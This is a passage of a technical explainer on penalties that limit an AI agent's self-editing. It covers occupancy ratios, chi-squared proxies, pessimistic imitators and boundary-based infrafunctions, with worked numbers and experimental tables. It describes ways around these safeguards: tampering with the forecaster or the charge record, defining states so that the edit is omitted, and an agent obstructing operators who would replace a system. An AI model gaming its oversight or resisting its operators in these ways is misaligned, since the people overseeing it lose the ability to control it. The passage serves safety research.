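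The agent must not be able to alter the forecasting program, the stored copy of β or the record of charges. Otherwise it could use the 8-token command, at a charge of 4 units, to make the forecaster return zero, then make the edit for 15 units and finish 31 units ahead. A good forecast for the command would include the second edit, but a forecast that covered only the command's immediate effect on behaviour would add no charge.

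### Charging for the states an agent reaches

Alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers to finite Markov decision processes, models with finitely many states in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Her "quantilal" policies limit how much more often the agent visits each state than the base policy would, rather than how much more often it takes each action.

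The limit applies to occupancy, the share of its time that an agent spends in a state, with later steps counting for less. If a run stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, the occupancy of a state is the probability that the agent is there when the run stops.

Kosoy starts from an unknown penalty on states. The designers know only that the penalty is never negative and that it averages at most 1 under the base policy. Her agent prepares for the worst penalty that fits this description, which falls entirely on the state whose occupancy has risen by the largest factor. The agent therefore maximises

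average reward − η × (largest ratio of the agent's occupancy to the base policy's, over all states).

η is the average amount by which the stated reward exceeds the true reward under the base policy. With this choice of η, the result is a lower bound on the true reward the agent will earn. For known environments, Kosoy proves that an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time, so the problem is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

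Consider a permanent edit that the base policy makes with probability p = 10^−6 at each step, with γ = 0.999. An agent that edits at its first step is in the edited state at every later step, so its occupancy of that state is γ, or 0.999. The base policy may also edit at any step and then stay edited, which gives an occupancy of

γp / (1 − γ + γp) = 0.000998.

The ratio is (1 − γ)/p + γ, or about 1,001. For the act of editing at a particular step, the ratio is 1,000,000.

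The difference arises because the base policy has many chances to edit. This discount gives an effective horizon of about 1,000 steps, and the base policy has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of editing within that horizon. If harm depends only on being in the edited state, an agent that edits at once does at most 1,001 times as much expected harm as the base policy, so the larger figure is stricter than necessary.

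The ratio falls as the agent looks further ahead.

| Discount factor γ | Base policy's occupancy of the edited state | Occupancy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099% | 10,001 |
| 0.999 | 0.0998% | 1,001 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99% | 101 |
| 0.999999 | 50% | 2 |

Under this rule, permanence lowers the penalty for staying in the edited state, because the agent has to make the edit only once. At γ = 0.999, a one-step edit made once would have a ratio of about 1,000, almost the same as the permanent edit. An agent that renewed the one-step edit at every opportunity would spend half its time in the edited state and have a ratio of about 500,000. The permanent edit keeps the agent in that state nearly all the time, with a ratio about one five-hundredth as large.

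The penalty can still be too large for the agent to make the edit. If the edit raises average reward by 0.05 units a step, as in the running example, the agent makes it only if η is below about 0.00005 units. If that example's surprisal of 150 nats is counted at every step, the horizon of 1,000 steps lowers the logarithm of the ratio only by ln 1,000, from 150 to 143.1.

Only the largest ratio counts, so smaller ones add nothing to the penalty. An agent that already visits some harmless state 50 times as often as the base policy does could make the permanent edit in about 5% of its runs without increasing its penalty.

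### What the state has to record

This works only if the state includes the edit. If the state includes a robot's position but not the contents of its instruction file, the edit doesn't change occupancy when the agent makes it. The rule would measure only where the edited robot later went.

At the other extreme, a state might record the complete history. An agent that edited at step 1 is then in a different state from one that edited at step 2, and the ratio for editing at step 1 returns to 1,000,000. A language-model agent's state is normally its whole transcript, so designers who wanted the lower ratio would have to define the state as a summary that leaves out when the edit happened.

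That choice also determines how much the rule penalizes later behaviour. Suppose the state records whether the agent is edited and what it did last, and π′ always takes an action that β would take 37% of the time in the same situation. The largest ratio rises from 1,001 to about 2,700 and stays there however long the behaviour continues. A frozen reference would add another nat to the penalty at every step. The occupancy rule is therefore a poor safeguard against harm that builds up gradually, unless the state includes a running total such as the number of files deleted so far.

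The calculation of 2,700 assumes that β chooses the comparison actions after the edit. If the new program's actions instead count as part of the environment, the ratio is 1,001 for every state reachable only through the edit, whatever π′ does there. So comparing states instead of actions leaves open which policy acts after the edit, just as the KL penalty does.

### Trials of occupancy penalties

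Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a broader argument for penalising occupancy. Small changes in individual actions can add up to a large change in where the agent ends up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a reward that favoured cheap treatment led an agent to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. Its individual doses looked ordinary, but the patient's glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

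They assume that the stated reward correlates with the true reward, with coefficient r, in the states and actions that the base policy visits. They then prove that an agent improves on the base policy's true reward if its gain in stated reward exceeds

σ √(1 − r²) × √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the stated reward under the base policy and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancies, without the factor of one half in the version described earlier. For the permanent edit at γ = 0.999, χ² is about 999. With σ = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.99, the edit would have to gain 0.45 units a step, nine times what it gains in the running example. They also prove that almost no penalty based on actions alone can give a guarantee of this kind.

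Their experiments compared the penalties in simulated traffic, pandemic policy and diabetes treatment, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands, and the occupancy columns count states and actions together.

| Task | No penalty | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | KL penalty on occupancy | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
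|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The clearest difference is in the diabetes task, where the KL penalty on actions did no better than the base policy. But each figure is a median of five training runs at that method's best penalty coefficient, which designers can't identify without measuring the true reward. Results also depended on what counted as a state. When the traffic experiment compared states without actions, the KL version had a median of −1.34 and a standard deviation of 22.6 across runs, so the penalty sometimes failed badly.

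No agent in these experiments could edit itself, and occupancy would be hard to measure for a rare edit. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated occupancy with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the agent's states from the base policy's. In a sample of 10,000 states from the base policy, about ten would be edited in the one-in-a-million example at γ = 0.999, and none would be for the 150-nat edit. The network could detect that the edited states were unusual, but not whether they were a thousand or 10^62 times too common.

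For chatbots that give a single answer, penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent, so the researchers had no separate occupancy result for language models. They expected the two penalties to differ once developers trained agents over many turns or with tools.

### A base policy that rules things out

An ordinary imitator gives some probability to everything a trusted person might do, and the agent can exploit any of it. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed a pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any plausible model of the person.

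The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by their probability given the evidence so far. It keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all models ranked above it. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

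The next table shows a file agent with three models, whose current probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. With α = 0.1, the imitator keeps all three.

| | Ask permission | Delete at once | Edit itself | Ask the demonstrator to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (50%) | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Model B (30%) | 80% | 19% | 1% | – |
| Model C (20%) | 94% | 5% | 1% | – |
| Ordinary imitator (weighted average) | 87.8% | 11.7% | 0.5% | – |
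| Pessimistic imitator (minimum) | 80% | 5% | 0% | 15% |

The self-edit has a surprisal of 5.3 nats when the base policy is the ordinary imitator, but its surprisal is infinite under the pessimistic imitator because one plausible model assigns it zero probability.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model of the demonstrator stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the weight the imitator initially gave it. Setting α to a hundredth of w makes this bound 99%. While the true model is in the set, the imitator's probability for an action can't exceed the demonstrator's. Cohen and colleagues point out that any agent within a KL budget measured from the pessimistic imitator would therefore also be within it if the software could measure from the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never make the edit, the agent can't make it.

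The guarantee also covers later actions. A pessimistic imitator may keep some models that predict a sudden change of habits after the edit, but including them in the minimum can't raise any probability. If the demonstrator would see the edit and carry on as before, and π′ diverges from that behaviour by 1 nat a step, the 1,000 later steps add at least 1,000 nats, and the penalty doesn't fade as the imitator learns to expect π′.

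### What pessimism requires

An agent compared with the pessimistic imitator must sometimes be allowed to do nothing. In the file example, the three possible actions have a combined probability of 85% under the imitator. An agent that never asked for help would diverge by at least −ln 0.85, or 0.16 nats, at each such step, and would use up a 20-nat budget in about 123 steps. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, preferably with a person ready to take over.

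Requests for help become rarer over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probability of asking for help, summed over all steps, has a finite expected value. The number of requests can still grow without limit. For example, a probability of 1/√n at step n would satisfy the theorem and still produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

In a test of the method, the imitator recommended restaurants to three demanding clients of a simulated travel agency. It had about half a million models of the demonstrator and used an α of 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or roughly 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation. No client left the agency. This is encouraging, but the true demonstrator was one of the imitator's models, and recommending restaurants gave the imitator no opportunity to change itself.

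The theorems' guarantees are much weaker than the simulation's results. If all the models started with equal weight, the limit on the sum of cubed probabilities is about 2 × 10^50, which is too large to be useful over 32,768 steps. Another theorem limits how often the imitator, acting alone, can cause an event that would be rare under the demonstrator. With the simulation's numbers, that limit is below 100% only for events with probability under about e^(−6 × 10^19), though it does rule out events that the demonstrator would never cause. The comparison of KL budgets doesn't depend on these loose limits, because it requires only that the true model remain in the set.

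That condition is hard to meet in practice because the imitator must have an exact model of the demonstrator among its hypotheses, and the designers must estimate how much weight that model started with to choose α. If α is too large, the imitator may discard the true model. If it is too small, the imitator keeps implausible models that disagree about everything, so it constantly asks for help.

Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble of separately trained models might be a step towards the still missing practical version, but where a catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to recommend it without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important hypothesis. Models trained on similar data could share a blind spot and all give a dangerous edit some probability. Cohen and colleagues also accept that the approach limits how far an agent can surpass people. It forbids an edit that would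 safely make the agent more capable if the demonstrator would never have made that edit, though the agent can still ask.

### Boundaries around familiar situations

Gillen's proposal for unfamiliar situations builds on infrafunctions, the worst-case scoring over a set of possible utility functions described earlier. The set depends on what the designers believe about errors in the stated utility, and the penalty for an edit depends heavily on the set.

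*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* calculates the penalty under a family of such beliefs. Suppose that, in a single decision, the base policy makes the edit one time in a million and the limit on the error is ε.

- If the average error under the base policy is at most ε, making the edit with certainty costs 1,000,000 × ε. This is the belief that leads to quantilizing.
- If the root-mean-square error is at most ε, the edit costs 1,000 × ε. The agent then favours actions in proportion to how far their score exceeds a threshold.
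- If the error is at most ε everywhere, the edit costs only ε, and the agent simply picks the best action that the base policy might take.

If ε is 0.0001 units and the edit gains 50 units, the agent refuses it under the first belief, where the penalty is 100 units, and accepts it under the others. Kosoy's occupancy rule applies the first of these penalties to states, and the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues is close to the second.

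Gillen proposed distinguishing between kinds of rare behaviour. Designers would draw simple, cautious boundaries around familiar states and policies, and the agent would assume a much lower worst-case utility once it crossed one. Simple boundaries should be easier to learn from a few mostly ordinary examples or an abstract description, and harder for an optimiser to get around.

A boundary might require, for instance, that only an approved program choose the agent's actions. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the agent must expect 0 on every step outside the boundary. In the running example, the unedited agent keeps 0.58 units a step after its penalty, so it would lose 580 units over 1,000 steps by making the edit, and the 0.63 a step it would otherwise expect from the edit would be ignored. The loss would be the same if a user's request made the text of the edit likely. If the designers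 restored the old program after ten steps, the loss would be only 5.8 units.

This rule comes closer than a KL penalty to penalizing what the edit does, but its effectiveness depends on what the boundary covers. If an approved program reads its goals from a file outside the boundary, the agent could change its behaviour completely by editing that file. A boundary wide enough to cover the file might also forbid routine updates.

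The agent must also recognise that a successor's actions can take it across the boundary. Gillen thought the agent could do this if the infrafunction treated the actions of programs the agent creates like the agent's own, or relied mainly on unfamiliar states as the warning sign. The agent could then work out while planning that a particular successor was a bad idea, without examining every possible policy beforehand.

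However, an agent that expects the worst from unfamiliar states has a reason to stop people from bringing them about. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its operators will replace a familiar system with a new one, and the agent would treat the result as outside the boundary for 1,000 steps. It expects to lose 58 units. If the agent could prevent the replacement with an action that has a surprisal of 30 nats and a KL penalty of 3 units, it would take that action, unless interfering with the operators also crossed a boundary.

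Gillen noticed this side effect and doubted that designers could avoid it. An infrafunction defined only over the agent's policies wouldn't give the agent this incentive, but it also wouldn't let the agent judge a successor by its consequences as they unfolded. To do that, the agent has to care about outcomes it didn't directly choose, including those that people choose.

One commenter on the post was uneasy about using the worst case, because it brings maximisation back in and makes the result depend on the shape of the set of utility functions. The commenter asked whether planning for the worst 10% of possibilities might serve the same purpose. This softer rule would reduce the penalty for crossing a boundary whenever the designers thought most unfamiliar programs were harmless.

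In a later post, *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025), Gillen compared extreme solutions to overfitting, where a model matches its training data in a strange way that fails on new data. He argued that methods for handling overfitting could also help with extreme solutions, and that an agent could shut down when it detected the problem. By analogy, designers might score a proposed edit on a second measure that the agent had never optimised, and halt the edit if the two scores disagreed sharply. Gillen says on his profile page that most of his writing from before mid-2023 doesn't represent his current views on how difficult alignment is.

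### The rules side by side

The charges in the table are in different units and concern different examples, so they show what each rule responds to but not which rule is strictest.

| Rule | Charge in the worked case | What makes the charge fall | What designers give up or must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future divergence in advance | 115 units for the running example | A forecast that is too low | A reliable prediction of π′, and accounting that the agent can't edit |
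| Occupancy ratio | 1,001 × η for a permanent one-in-a-million edit | A longer horizon, or a state that omits the edit | Protection against harm that the state doesn't record |
| Pessimistic imitator | Infinite if the demonstrator would never edit | Losing the true model of the demonstrator | Full autonomy, since the agent must ask for help, and any method that can run today |
| Boundaries | 580 units for the running example | A successor that stays inside the boundary | Useful unfamiliar edits, and an agent with no reason to obstruct people |
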